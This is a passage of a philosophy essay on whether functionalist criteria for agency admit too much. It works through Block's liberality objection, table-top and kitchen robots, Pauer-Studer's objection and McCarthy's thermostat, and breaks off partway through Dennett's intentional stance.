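# Do functionalist criteria for agency count too many things as agents? From simple robots to the China brain and prompt pipelines

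## The three conditions for agency and the charge that they admit too much

An agent is something that acts, like a person opening a window, rather than something that merely moves or has things happen to it, like the window. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Functionalists define agency by how a thing works, regardless of what it is made of. They count anything as an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on the two together. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit used an account of this kind to argue that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right, in addition to the people who belong to them. Critics reply that this definition is so undemanding that it also includes simple machines, economies and many other things that few people would call agents.

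The dispute grew out of the philosophy of mind and now extends to artificial systems. Hong Yu Wong (2025) complains that writers give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but simply assume that these systems can act. A working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), still starts from the question of what agency is and how the term can apply to artificial systems at all.

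### What the conditions require

The most compact statement of the definition comes from List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An entity is an intentional agent if it meets "at least three conditions":

1. It has "representational states, which encode its 'beliefs' about how things are".
2. It has motivational states: "'desires' or 'goals' as to how it would like things to be".
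3. It has "a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states", and so to pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In List's example, he wants tea, believes that there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there to get some. Neither state alone would produce the trip, because the desire does not determine which room he should go to and the belief gives him no reason to leave his chair. If he came to believe that the tea was in the office, the same desire would lead him there instead.

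A representational state, such as a belief, is any inner state that comes and goes with some condition in the world and guides behaviour accordingly. A motivational state, such as a desire, specifies how things should be and prompts action when they are otherwise. Neither definition mentions language, deliberation or feeling. Adult humans have all of these, along with emotions, hopes and a capacity to reason about what they ought to do, but List treats them as marks of a more sophisticated agent, not as requirements for agency. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) calls the conditions "quite minimal" and counts chimpanzees, cats, dogs, bats and robots among the things that can meet them.

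### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalism began as a general theory of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), it is the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain depends "solely on its function, or the role it plays". The encyclopedia's deliberately crude example defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. In human beings, some nerve activity may play that role. On this view, if a silicon circuit played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Ned Block's *What is functionalism?* (1996) compares the concept of a carburettor, which applies to whatever mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion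 engine.

Early functionalists made the idea precise with a machine table, which lists the output and next state for each combination of state and input. Block's older paper, *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to its second state, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These four entries fully define the two states, so gears, transistors or a clerk behind a panel could realise them. One could label the first state a desire for a dime and the second a desire for a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist would say a Coke machine desires anything. Functionalists make the analogous claim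 about a vastly more complex table.

Roles would be too easy to fill if a system only had to match the inputs and outputs that actually occurred. Block illustrates this with a bucket of water. Suppose that someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice. Afterwards, we can pair the bucket's physical condition at each shout with a state of a device that tells odd totals from even ones, and pair the heat the bucket gives off with the device's answers. This does not make the bucket such a device, because a real one would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. The same requirement applies to agency. Something that happens to drift towards the kitchen does not thereby have a belief about tea, unless it would have gone elsewhere had the tea been elsewhere.

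List treats agency as multiply realisable. Its hardware can be biological, as in animals, electronic, as in robots, or social, as in organised groups. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures.

### Liberality and chauvinism

*Troubles with Functionalism* also named two ways a theory of mind can go wrong. "Liberalism" is ascribing mental properties to things that lack them, and "chauvinism" is denying them to things that have them. "Liberality" is a clearer word for the first error, since Block's "liberalism" also has a political sense. Writers on group agency also call it "overgeneration".

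Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberality and physicalists of chauvinism. Behaviourists equated a desire with a pattern of responses to inputs, so they had to attribute the desire to anything that responded in the right way, whatever went on inside it. Physicalists equated pain with a brain state, so they had to deny pain to any creature that lacked that state. Block made both charges against functionalism, and thought that functionalists who avoided liberality would become as chauvinist as the physicalists.

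Block's best-known case is an imagined nation whose citizens do the work of a single brain by radio. A functionalist might exclude such a system by requiring the detailed inner processing that scientific psychology finds in human beings, as well as the rough, commonsense pattern of causes and effects. Block replies by imagining Martians who trade with us, read our novels and science journals, and go to our films. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that the species work on opposite designs. They differ in whether they save memory or computation, and in whether they reason from a few axioms with many rules or from many axioms with few rules. By the stricter standard, the Martians have no thoughts or desires. Block calls that crude human chauvinism, and it is hard to disagree, given how much of their behaviour would be unintelligible without supposing that they think.

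The same problem arises in describing inputs and outputs. Defining outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, and defining them as nerve impulses excludes machines. A purely abstract definition excludes so little that a suitably manipulated national economy might qualify. Writing human physiology into the theory, as the philosopher William Lycan proposed, does not help either, because Block's Martians may have quite different bodies.

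Block concludes that every version of functionalism is either too liberal or too chauvinist. He allows that a "universal psychology", a theory covering every creature with a mind, would avoid both faults in its account of inner processing, but he sees no way of telling at present whether such a theory is possible. He argues that every physical description of inputs and outputs, however, has one fault or the other.

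Theories of agency face the same two risks. Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A definition based on adults who deliberate and can explain themselves would avoid liberality, but it would not account for the agency of most animals.

### Agency, experience and responsibility

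Block's examples concern minds in general, and pain above all, whereas List's conditions concern only agency. The difference matters because adult humans normally have three properties together, but other things can have some of them without the others: intentional agency, which consists in meeting List's conditions; phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience; and moral responsibility, or being a fit target for blame and praise. A cat pursues a goal when it hunts and presumably feels something as it does so, but nobody seriously blames it for killing a bird. If List is right, a company can act and bear responsibility, though it probably feels nothing.

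List defends the separation of agency from experience by distinguishing two senses of "conscious". In the first, functional sense, an organisation can be conscious of a fact if it holds the information and can report it and act on it. The second sense is felt experience. There seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a being that functions exactly as a person does but experiences nothing, so a description of how something functions does not by itself settle whether it feels. List also cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants were much readier to ascribe intentions to groups than conscious feelings. This is some evidence that ordinary speakers already distinguish agency from experience, but it is weaker evidence about what agency is, and List notes another study suggesting that such intuitions vary between cultures.

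Many objections lose their force once we separate agency from other properties, such as the ability to feel. That a company cannot have a headache counts against its being an agent only if agents must be able to feel. Even Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, sees good reason to credit a whole system with beliefs when little men inside a head carry out the operations that human psychology describes. He doubts only that the system has felt qualities.

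Responsibility also requires more than agency. List uses Johannes Himmelreich's phrase "merely minimal agent" for something that can act but cannot bear responsibility. A robotic floor cleaner, for example, could have goals even though it would be silly to blame it.

A critic may still want to make consciousness part of the definition of agency. List replies that this would link the two by stipulation without explaining either, and that the thin notion is more useful to the sciences. The reply is reasonable, but the critic may not have been asking which notion is more useful to economists and biologists.

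### Realism and interpretivism

There is also a disagreement among friends of the three conditions about what meeting them amounts to. Daniel Dennett proposed a test, the intentional stance: can one usefully predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires? Interpretivists hold that being an agent consists in passing this test. For a realist such as List, being an agent consists in really having the states and the capacity that the conditions describe, and success in interpreting something as an agent is "merely indicative". List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares a driving licence. Holding one is a good indicator that a person can drive, but the ability to drive does not consist in holding it. (Some readers class the 2011 book with Pettit as interpretivist, since it leans heavily on Dennett's test. List's later papers are explicit.)

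The choice between interpretivism and realism affects what a critic has to show. A critic can refute an interpretivist by finding something that is thoroughly predictable as an agent but is not one. A realist can answer such a case by examining the thing's inner states. If none of them functions as a belief or a goal, the successful predictions were misleading evidence. But if the right inner states are present, a realist cannot dismiss the case by arguing that talk of beliefs adds nothing to a mechanical explanation, because realists treat explanatory usefulness as evidence of agency, not as part of what agency is.

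Finding a mechanism inside a system doesn't show that the system isn't an agent. List points out that one can describe a computer as electricity flowing through chips, as a series of logical operations, or as a machine running an application, and that all three descriptions may be correct. In the same way, a person is both a biophysical system and someone who votes and keeps promises. A critic who objects that a system "is only following its program" therefore still has to say which of the states required for agency it lacks.

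### The objection and three replies

Set out as an argument, the liberality objection has two premises and a conclusion:

- The criteria count X as an agent.
- X is not an agent.
- So the criteria are wrong.

The argument is valid, and one good example of X would be enough, since the criteria are supposed to be sufficient for agency. List is slightly unclear about whether he is committed to their sufficiency. His phrase "at least three conditions" leaves room for a fourth, but a page later he writes that to be an agent is to satisfy the three.

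A defender can deny that X meets the criteria. Where it works, this reply concedes the least, but the defender must say what X lacks, perhaps a state that really tracks its surroundings or a goal distinct from the response that serves it. List leans toward this reply when he says that some systems of limited capacity and autonomy may be "best viewed as advanced tools".

The defender can instead accept that X is an agent and treat the contrary intuition as a mistake. Block gives a fair standard for judging this move in *Troubles with Functionalism*. He says we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. Someone who accepts an odd agent should therefore be able to explain why it seems odd, for instance because people tacitly expect agents to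 feel or to deserve blame. It is also easier to accept X as an agent if agency comes in degrees. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung replaces the yes-or-no test with a profile that covers goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. On such a view, X may be an agent and still score very low on these dimensions.

The remaining option is to grant the objection and add a condition that excludes X. The history of functionalism suggests caution. Hilary Putnam wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain, so he stipulated that nothing able to feel pain can be divided into parts that could each feel pain. Block considers a refined version that forbids such parts only where they play a crucial role in organising the whole. In his counterexample, beings smaller than electrons build spaceships that mimic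 our elementary particles, and a traveller who eats and breathes the resulting matter gradually comes to be made of it. The traveller's synapses work as before, so it would be strange to say that the traveller no longer feels pain, yet the refined rule implies this. Other philosophers require that a system's states have a purpose, as hearts have the purpose of pumping blood. Block objects that if evolution supplies the purpose, a person whose grandparents formed by chance from particles in a swamp would have no thoughts.

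Defenders of group agency need the criteria to be broad, so it matters especially to them which reply succeeds. List and Pettit define agency in general before they ask whether any group has it, and their motivating example is a robot. Deborah Tollefsen remarks, in a passage that List quotes, that beginning with a definition that required consciousness would rule groups out immediately. The positive case for group agency draws on explanations in social science. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as pursuing goals. List argues that if no adequate explanation can do without that treatment, there is provisional reason to think that firms and states really are agents.

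Whether the criteria admit too much matters in practice because it bears on whether a company can be held responsible for harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. If the company was an agent, it is at least a candidate for bearing the responsibility that its employees individually did not. But if the criteria also admit things that are plainly not agents, meeting them would not show that a company is an agent, and any condition added to exclude those things would have to leave the company in.

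## A robot that tidies a room

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit introduce their account with a small robot that has bug-like eyes and keeps the objects on a table upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes how the robot's receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the table. When one is on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction.

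The robot can fail in two ways. Under certain lighting it may register a fallen bottle as upright and leave it alone. Or it may register the bottle correctly but knock it to the floor while trying to lift it, because the bottle is near the edge of the table. Pettit calls the first failure epistemic and the second practical. The distinction is some reason to credit the robot with a representation, since its reading can be wrong while its goal and grip are fine. An agent needs to be reliable only in normal circumstances, and Pettit adds that they must be normal "by independent criteria", since otherwise one could excuse any failure by calling the circumstances abnormal.

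List and Pettit also hold agents to standards of rationality. According to Laukyte's *Artificial agents among us* (2017), these standards require an agent's representations and goals to fit its environment, one another, and its actions. The misread bottle violates the standard of fit with the environment, and the bottle on the floor violates the standard of fit with action. A machine with one goal and a few readings can easily keep its attitudes consistent, since it has to do little more than avoid registering the same bottle as both upright and fallen. Laukyte calls the robot a "bare-bones" agent, which seems right.

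The argument does not depend on the robot's eyes, but they may influence the reader. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* discusses a psychological model on which people quickly and automatically classify a thing as an agent if it has facial features, interacts with them or moves in distinctive ways. They are then inclined to ascribe many mental states to it, including pain. If the model is correct, a reader who finds it natural to call the robot an agent may be responding to its face and movements. That response would not support the three conditions, which do not mention faces, so the case for counting the robot as an agent has to rest on how it works.

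### The kitchen robot, condition by condition

Pettit's 2014 article *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* describes a different robot, which works in a kitchen and puts whatever people drop on the floor into the bin. Its goal is to keep the floor clear of dropped things. Watching it put one teaspoon in the bin would not establish this, because the same behavior fits many other goals, such as collecting cutlery or removing shiny things. The robot might also be running through a fixed series of movements that happened to begin beside the spoon.

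Changing the situation tests whether the robot has the goal of tidying, because each success rules out a rival description of what it is doing. If the robot also puts a crust of bread in the bin, it is not just collecting cutlery. If someone carries it into another room and it clears that floor too, it is not just repeating a route through the kitchen. Pettit treats success with another object or in another room as evidence that the robot has the goal.

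The robot's representation is the inner state that occurs when an object is on the floor and varies with the object's location. One could check this by moving the spoon while the robot is on its way. If the robot changes course, some state inside it is tracking the spoon. If it closes its gripper on the empty tile where the spoon used to be, it still has a representation, but an outdated one. A robot that bins only objects dropped on a single spot may have no state that tracks location.

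The last condition, a capacity to act on the two states together, is harder to check. With a person, we can test this by keeping the belief fixed and changing the desire. Someone who knows there is tea in the kitchen stays put if they are not thirsty. The kitchen robot has only one goal and never loses it, so an observer may wonder whether it has a goal at all or whether its sensor readings simply trigger its movements.

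O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee with this limitation. The bee registers nectar, and that state directly triggers flight towards it. Because no desire comes between the two, the bee keeps trying to reach the nectar even when there is abundant evidence of a barrier it cannot pass. O'Brien suggests that a desire-like state would help if its force weakened when the creature had information that the desired outcome was out of reach. We could test the kitchen robot in the same way by putting the spoon behind a sheet of glass. A robot that pushes against the glass until its battery runs out is like the bee. One that gives up, deals with a crust elsewhere and returns when the glass has gone gives much better evidence of having a goal separate from its response to any one sensor reading.

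Pettit's conditions do not obviously require the more sophisticated robot. Pettit allows an agent to have only one goal, and leaves open what kind of representations guide it.

### Internal and situational robustness

Pettit's 2014 article requires an agent to pursue its goal across a range of circumstances (situational robustness) and across a range of variations in the inner details that realise its states (internal robustness).

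The argument for situational robustness is that pursuing a purpose is not enough for agency. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent for that reason. The sunflower lacks flexibility because it adjusts only to the angle of the sun, while the table-top robot adjusts to what has fallen, how far away it is and in which direction.

The requirement also separates some groups from others. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and succeed, but they are not organised to pursue that purpose or any other in different circumstances. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan helpful individuals would have come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures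 for working out what to do when circumstances change, so there is usually a fact about how it would respond.

Internal robustness is robustness to changes in the machinery. A robot is never in exactly the same physical condition twice: its battery drains, its wheels wear, and a few elements of its camera fail. If it could bin a spoon only when every voltage in its circuits had one precise value, its success on a given morning would be a fluke, explained by the voltages rather than by its goal. If it would still have binned the spoon had the voltages been slightly different, then we learn something from its goal of a clear floor that we don't learn from the exact voltages. This is multiple realisability within a single machine. The corresponding demand on a company is that it should keep adjusting its attitudes to circumstances "robustly over changes in or of its personnel", as Pettit puts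 it. A firm that stopped doing this whenever a particular clerk went on leave would do badly by this standard.

The two kinds of robustness can come apart. A heavy steel arm that sweeps one tile might keep working through decades of rust and yet be useless a metre away. A delicate experimental robot might manage any room in the house but stop if one wire worked loose. (Neither requirement, at least as stated so far, says where the control must come from, and systems that someone rigs from outside exploit the gap.)

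### How much robustness is enough?

Pettit declines to say how much robustness a system needs to be an agent. The 2023 article is no more definite, requiring the variations to be "more significant, intuitively" than those the sunflower copes with. Four versions of the kitchen robot show how much this leaves undecided.

| Version | What it copes with | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| An arm fixed above one tile, which sweeps the tile into a chute | Anything light that lands on the tile | An object on the next tile |
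| A wheeled robot that recognises only spoons and carries its own bin | Spoons on the floor, in most rooms | A crust of bread, or anything else that is not a spoon |
| A robot that finds dropped objects and the bin by sight | Most small objects, in most rooms | A closed door, or a jammed gripper |
| A robot that also looks for other routes and nudges things along when its gripper jams | Obstacles, some damage, objects it must leave until later | A flight of stairs |

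The robot in the third row passes Pettit's checks with another object and another room. The fixed arm would sweep away a crust as readily as a spoon, but it can do nothing in another room, and most people would probably class it with mousetraps and conveyor belts. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition would probably also exclude the arm, since it allows us to attribute beliefs and wants only when doing so groups behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. The robot that recognises only spoons works in other rooms but ignores the crust, and Pettit's account doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

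The spoon robot cannot support the liberality objection if the criteria don't settle whether it is an agent. Vagueness alone is no great fault, since "tall" and "bald" are vague but usable. But when the threshold is missing, a defender can adjust it to suit the case, demanding more robustness when a critic offers a simple gadget as a counterexample and less when the candidate is a company or a court. To avoid that suspicion, a defender would have to fix the threshold, at least roughly, before looking at the disputed cases.

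Leaving the matter to intuition creates another problem. Defenders of the functionalist conditions sometimes need to argue that a critic's intuition is wrong, such as the intuition that it is absurd to call a state an agent. If intuition decides how much robustness is enough, defenders can no longer use the conditions to correct it. A critic who finds the third robot intuitively too inflexible has then simply set a higher threshold.

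One could instead drop the threshold and let agency come in degrees. Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, suggests that List and Pettit could say this in reply to critics who point out how little group agents resemble individual ones. On that view, the fixed arm has a trace of agency and the robot in the last row has a good deal more, and it no longer matters much where agency begins. But robustness alone would make a poor scale. A competent tidying machine might outrank a human infant, who fails at much of what it tries and whom small changes in circumstances can stop. The scale would have to include other things, such as the number of goals a system can have and its ability to acquire new ones.

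List's own remarks reflect the difficulty. List puts robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots among the limited systems, some of which may be only advanced tools, yet a machine that stands bottles upright seems no more capable than a floor cleaner. List may still be consistent, because he contrasts tools with "genuinely autonomous agents", and a system might be an agent without being autonomous. But then calling a machine a tool does not mean it isn't an agent.

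### Pauer-Studer's objection

In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer argues that a functional account can explain the robot's movements, but that the robot is "not an agent in the full sense" and we can attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically. The functional model describes the causes of an action, as when a hungry man walks to the café round the corner because he believes there is food there. But the man's hunger is also a reason to go, and he can decide whether to go by weighing it against other reasons, such as the merits of cooking at home. In Pauer-Studer's view, agency requires this kind of reflection, and the resulting intention must move the body.

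A robot's program takes it from a sensor reading to a movement without the robot having to choose how to act. Pauer-Studer says that the program is the defining element of the robot's agency, so if the program fails, there is no robot left. A person or a group has to choose how to turn its attitudes into action, which shows that it is more than a "mechanical responder to its program".

List and Pettit discuss reflection later, through a problem about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that the contract prohibited an act and that the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract prohibited the act, and the third accepts only that the defendant did it. A majority therefore accepts each point, yet two judges would find the defendant not liable. The court can avoid this inconsistency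 by voting on the two points and letting the verdict follow from them. List and Pettit say that a group that does this performs like a "reason-driven agent", and they conclude that group agents need a capacity for critical reflection.

Pauer-Studer objects that a voting procedure is a means to a group's ends, so there must already be an agent that can judge whether the procedure suits those ends. List and Pettit have in effect added a normative account of agency to a functional one without connecting the two. Their functional account doesn't explain why an agent should be able to reflect.

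Pauer-Studer instead offers a constitutive account, on which something must meet certain standards to be an agent. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the analogy of a house, which may be shabby but needs some minimal arrangement of walls and roof to be a house. For Korsgaard, the standards of agency are principles of practical reasoning, including Kant's categorical imperative. Pauer-Studer finds this too ambitious, because people who act very badly are still agents. David Velleman's more modest standard is that agents try to do what makes sense to them. Pauer-Studer adds that what makes sense to an agent depends on its "normative identity", the values, norms and projects it endorses. A group gets this identity from its constitution, which makes it a university, a trade union or a cartel, and so determines which procedures and actions make sense for it.

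Pauer-Studer's standard is attractive as an answer to the liberality problem because it excludes the kitchen robot and keeps the company, as a defender of group agency would want. The problem is that it also excludes some animals and very young children. In one of O'Brien's examples, a hungry cat stalking a pigeon notices a large dog, breaks off and lies down in the sun to wait. O'Brien supposes that the cat retreats just because it finds the dog threatening, without judging that going on would be a mistake or recognising that it has more than one option. In the companion example, a child stops reaching for an apple because she thinks that it belongs to her friend and that taking it would be wrong. The child meets Pauer-Studer's standard, or comes close to it, but the cat does not. Neither does an eight-month-old infant who crawls across the carpet to get a ball.

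If reflection is necessary for having beliefs and desires at all, the cat wants the pigeon and the infant wants the ball only metaphorically. Block called this kind of error chauvinism, and it seems a lot to accept just to exclude a simple robot. Pauer-Studer could avoid it by insisting on the words "in the full sense". The cat would then be an agent in some lesser sense, with literal beliefs and desires but no capacity to assess them. But then the robot's failure to reflect would show only that it is not a full agent, which List and Pettit never said it was. The claim that its beliefs and desires are metaphorical would need a separate argument, perhaps that the robot's states are too crude or that only living creatures can have beliefs.

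Loosening the program's control over the robot would not do much to make it an agent either. O'Brien imagines a computer in which a given reading has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a goal that the designer installed. The designer no longer settles what the computer does, but it is not clear that the computer has gained any control. Pauer-Studer is right that a person's decision whether to go to the café involves more than freedom from a program.

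### Non-personal agents

Pettit's 2014 article, published in the same issue of *Erkenntnis* as Pauer-Studer's, can be used to reply to it. On this view, the kitchen robot is an agent, but a non-personal one. It forms representations and acts on them, but it cannot ask whether a representation is correct or a goal is worth having, and so cannot correct itself based on the answer. A person differs from the robot in having this capacity to judge and control their own attitudes.

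This concedes a good deal to Pauer-Studer. She quotes an earlier article in which Pettit admits that the model of beliefs and desires is not a "comprehensive depiction of agency". Both agree that the robot does not reflect, that persons do, and that reflection is necessary for the kind of agency that interests us most in companies and governments. Their remaining disagreement about the robot is largely about where to start using the word "agent". Pettit's usage has the advantage of including cats and infants without any special provision for them. Like the robot, they are non-personal agents, although infants normally become persons.

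Pettit's distinction also partly connects the two accounts that Pauer-Studer found side by side, because a person must have attitudes in order to judge them. When the man outside the café asks himself whether his hunger is a good enough reason to go in, he is examining the states that the functional account describes, and if he decides against going, his decision must affect those states in some way. On this view, a person is an agent of the simple sort that can also judge its own beliefs and desires.

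Pauer-Studer would answer that responsiveness to reasons is a normative matter, which no purely functional description can capture. This is partly right, since whether hunger is a good reason for going to the café is not a question about anyone's inner workings. But a functional description does seem able to cover whether a system examines its desires and changes course when it finds fault with them. A court's written procedures for reviewing its own judgments, for example, describe such a function in some detail.

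The distinction also makes it less absurd to count the kitchen robot as an agent, since very little follows from calling something a non-personal agent. Laukyte reports that List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility include a capacity for normative judgement, which the robot plainly lacks. The broad definition of agency is easier to accept because less depends on it, but someone who wants to hold a company responsible must still show that the company, unlike the robot, is a personal agent.

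### What a robot and a dog have in common

Even if a broad category of agents is harmless, it may not be useful. O'Brien doubts that a notion of intentional agent wide enough to include insects, higher animals and adult humans would be of much theoretical use, because its members would differ so much that we could say little in general about their capacities, their moral entitlements or the kinds of action open to them. Including the kitchen robot makes the group even more varied. Unlike the robot, a dog is alive, which some philosophers think essential to agency. It also learns, gets frightened and has to choose between competing desires.

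Some generalisations nevertheless hold of both the dog and the robot. A dog looking for a ball tends to go round if someone blocks the direct path, and so does a sufficiently flexible robot looking for a spoon. Both go to where the object appears to be, so hiding it and leaving a convincing substitute elsewhere can send either to the wrong place. Either may fail because it is misinformed, in which case better information helps, or because it is clumsy, in which case it needs a better grip. These generalisations are thin, but they do not depend on what the system is made of, and they would not hold of a sunflower or a falling stone. The concept of a clock is similarly thin, since it applies whether the mechanism uses a pendulum or a quartz crystal, but we can still use it to say that a clock is running fast.

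Scientists also use models this general. List points out that behavioural ecologists apply game theory to animals, much as economists apply rational-actor models to firms. In both cases, researchers attribute goals and information to what they study without assuming that it reflects or feels. The success of these models is a reason to keep a category that ignores those differences. It is a weaker reason to include the kitchen robot, because an engineer with the robot's source code can predict its behaviour without such a model, though a visitor to the kitchen cannot.

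O'Brien tentatively proposes a different way of unifying the category, which is to require that all intentional agents have a first-person perspective. The cat and the child both have one, in that there is something it is like to be them, and how things feel to them helps guide what they do. We understand why a child reaches for an apple partly because we know what it is like to be hungry. Such a perspective would give intentional agents something substantial in common, despite their different capacities for thought. O'Brien admits that the condition is "no shoo-in", since there may be artificial agents that feel nothing.

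The proposal would keep the dog in the category and presumably exclude the robot. It would also exclude companies and states, if List is right that they probably feel nothing. A supporter of group agency therefore cannot use it to exclude the robot, and has some reason to accept a less demanding category that includes both the robot and groups.

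## A thermostat

A thermostat is much simpler than a robot that clears a kitchen floor, so it is a harder test of the three conditions. Suppose someone sets one to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In Bennett's example in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the switch closes and turns the furnace on when the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees, then opens and turns the furnace off when it rises to 70. Between those temperatures the switch stays as it was, so on a cold night the furnace is on at 68 degrees if the room is warming up and off if it is cooling down.

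In many older thermostats, the sensor is a coil made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it winds and unwinds as the air warms and cools. The coil's shape is the obvious candidate for a representational state, because it varies with the room's temperature and guides what the thermostat does. The dial's position looks like a motivational state, because it sets the target temperature, and the furnace comes on when the room is colder than that. The switch responds to the coil and the dial together.

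We can check this by changing one state and keeping the other fixed, as we would with a person who wants tea. If the room is at 67 degrees with the furnace off, turning the dial up to 75 starts the furnace, even though the room is no colder. If we leave the dial alone and open a window, the furnace starts once the temperature reaches 66. The thermostat is a clearer case than the kitchen robot in this respect, because the robot's only goal never changes.

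The thermostat is also a clearer case than Block's Coke machine, which has a state that Block compared to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel; it only waits for one. The thermostat, by contrast, does something that tends to bring the room to the temperature set on its dial. Taken at face value, the three conditions count it as an agent, and anyone who finds that absurd has to say what is missing.

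### McCarthy's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that we could legitimately ascribe beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) gives his thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heat is on. On his account, it also has no beliefs about its own beliefs and does not understand the concept "too cold".

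McCarthy also considers crediting the thermostat with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He is unsure which description is better, but he would use the second description to allow for a faulty thermometer. The second description also fits List's conditions better, because "too cold" combines the state of the room with the goal, which the conditions separate.

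McCarthy admits that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he is partly trying to provoke. His reasons for ascribing beliefs apply mostly to more complicated machines. Even with a program's full code, we usually cannot observe what state it is in. Simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations will establish a general statement about its behaviour. A description in terms of beliefs and goals may also be easier to follow than the code, closer to what the designer intended, and more useful for comparing programs. For example, if a shared computer will not run someone's program, the reason may be that it believes he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. A technician can often test such hypotheses while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

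McCarthy gives an example from his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water's temperature. Neither was wrong; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. In Pettit's terms, this was a practical failure rather than an epistemic one.

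These are all reasons for talking about beliefs, and McCarthy says they arise from the limits of our knowledge. A realist such as List wants to know whether the thermostat really has the relevant states, and a technician's convenience is at best evidence that it does. McCarthy comes closer to this question with his criteria for a good ascription. The beliefs we ascribe should include the obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as observations come in, be as consistent as possible, and make the behaviour reasonable given the system's goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as we can, and so none to a stone. The thermostat meets these criteria, though something with three simple beliefs and no reasoning could hardly fail the tests of consistency and consequence.

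### Searle's reply

The philosopher John Searle found this preposterous. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for BBC radio, Searle (1984) described asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs, namely that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right.

Searle argues in the lecture that a computer program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and that such rules cannot give the symbols a meaning. He imagines himself in a room, using an English rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. He could answer as well as a native speaker without understanding any Chinese.

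Even if this argument works against programs, it doesn't obviously apply to an old-fashioned thermostat, which has no program and manipulates no symbols. Its coil unwinds because of the temperature. Searle considers a robot whose symbols come from television cameras, and replies that causal connections with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them. If that is right, the coil's connection with the temperature is irrelevant too. But functionalists hold that a suitable connection, together with the right role in guiding behaviour, makes something a representation. Searle's reply assumes that they are wrong, so the case against the thermostat rests mainly on the intuition that it has no beliefs.

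McCarthy (1980) had already answered an earlier attack by Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He denies that his view ascribes beliefs to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. It ascribes them only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, as it sometimes is with thermostats. For instance, it makes sense to tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, cites similar language in a manufacturer's instructions for an electric blanket. They warned that if the blanket's control was on a radiator, it would "think" the whole room was hot and make the bed too cold.

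To explain why the claim sounds odd, McCarthy compares thermostats to small numbers. We would not need a number system if we only counted single objects, but it would be perverse to leave zero and one out of the system we have. The thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero. Block's standard requires this sort of explanation from someone who accepts an absurd-sounding consequence. The comparison is imperfect because a thermostat's beliefs never combine to produce new ones, whereas the number one takes part in ordinary arithmetic, since adding it to itself gives two. Much of what we know about beliefs concerns how they combine in this way.

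### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives a more general account of when such talk is justified. It distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the thing's composition and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or silicon chips.

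The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, this means the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
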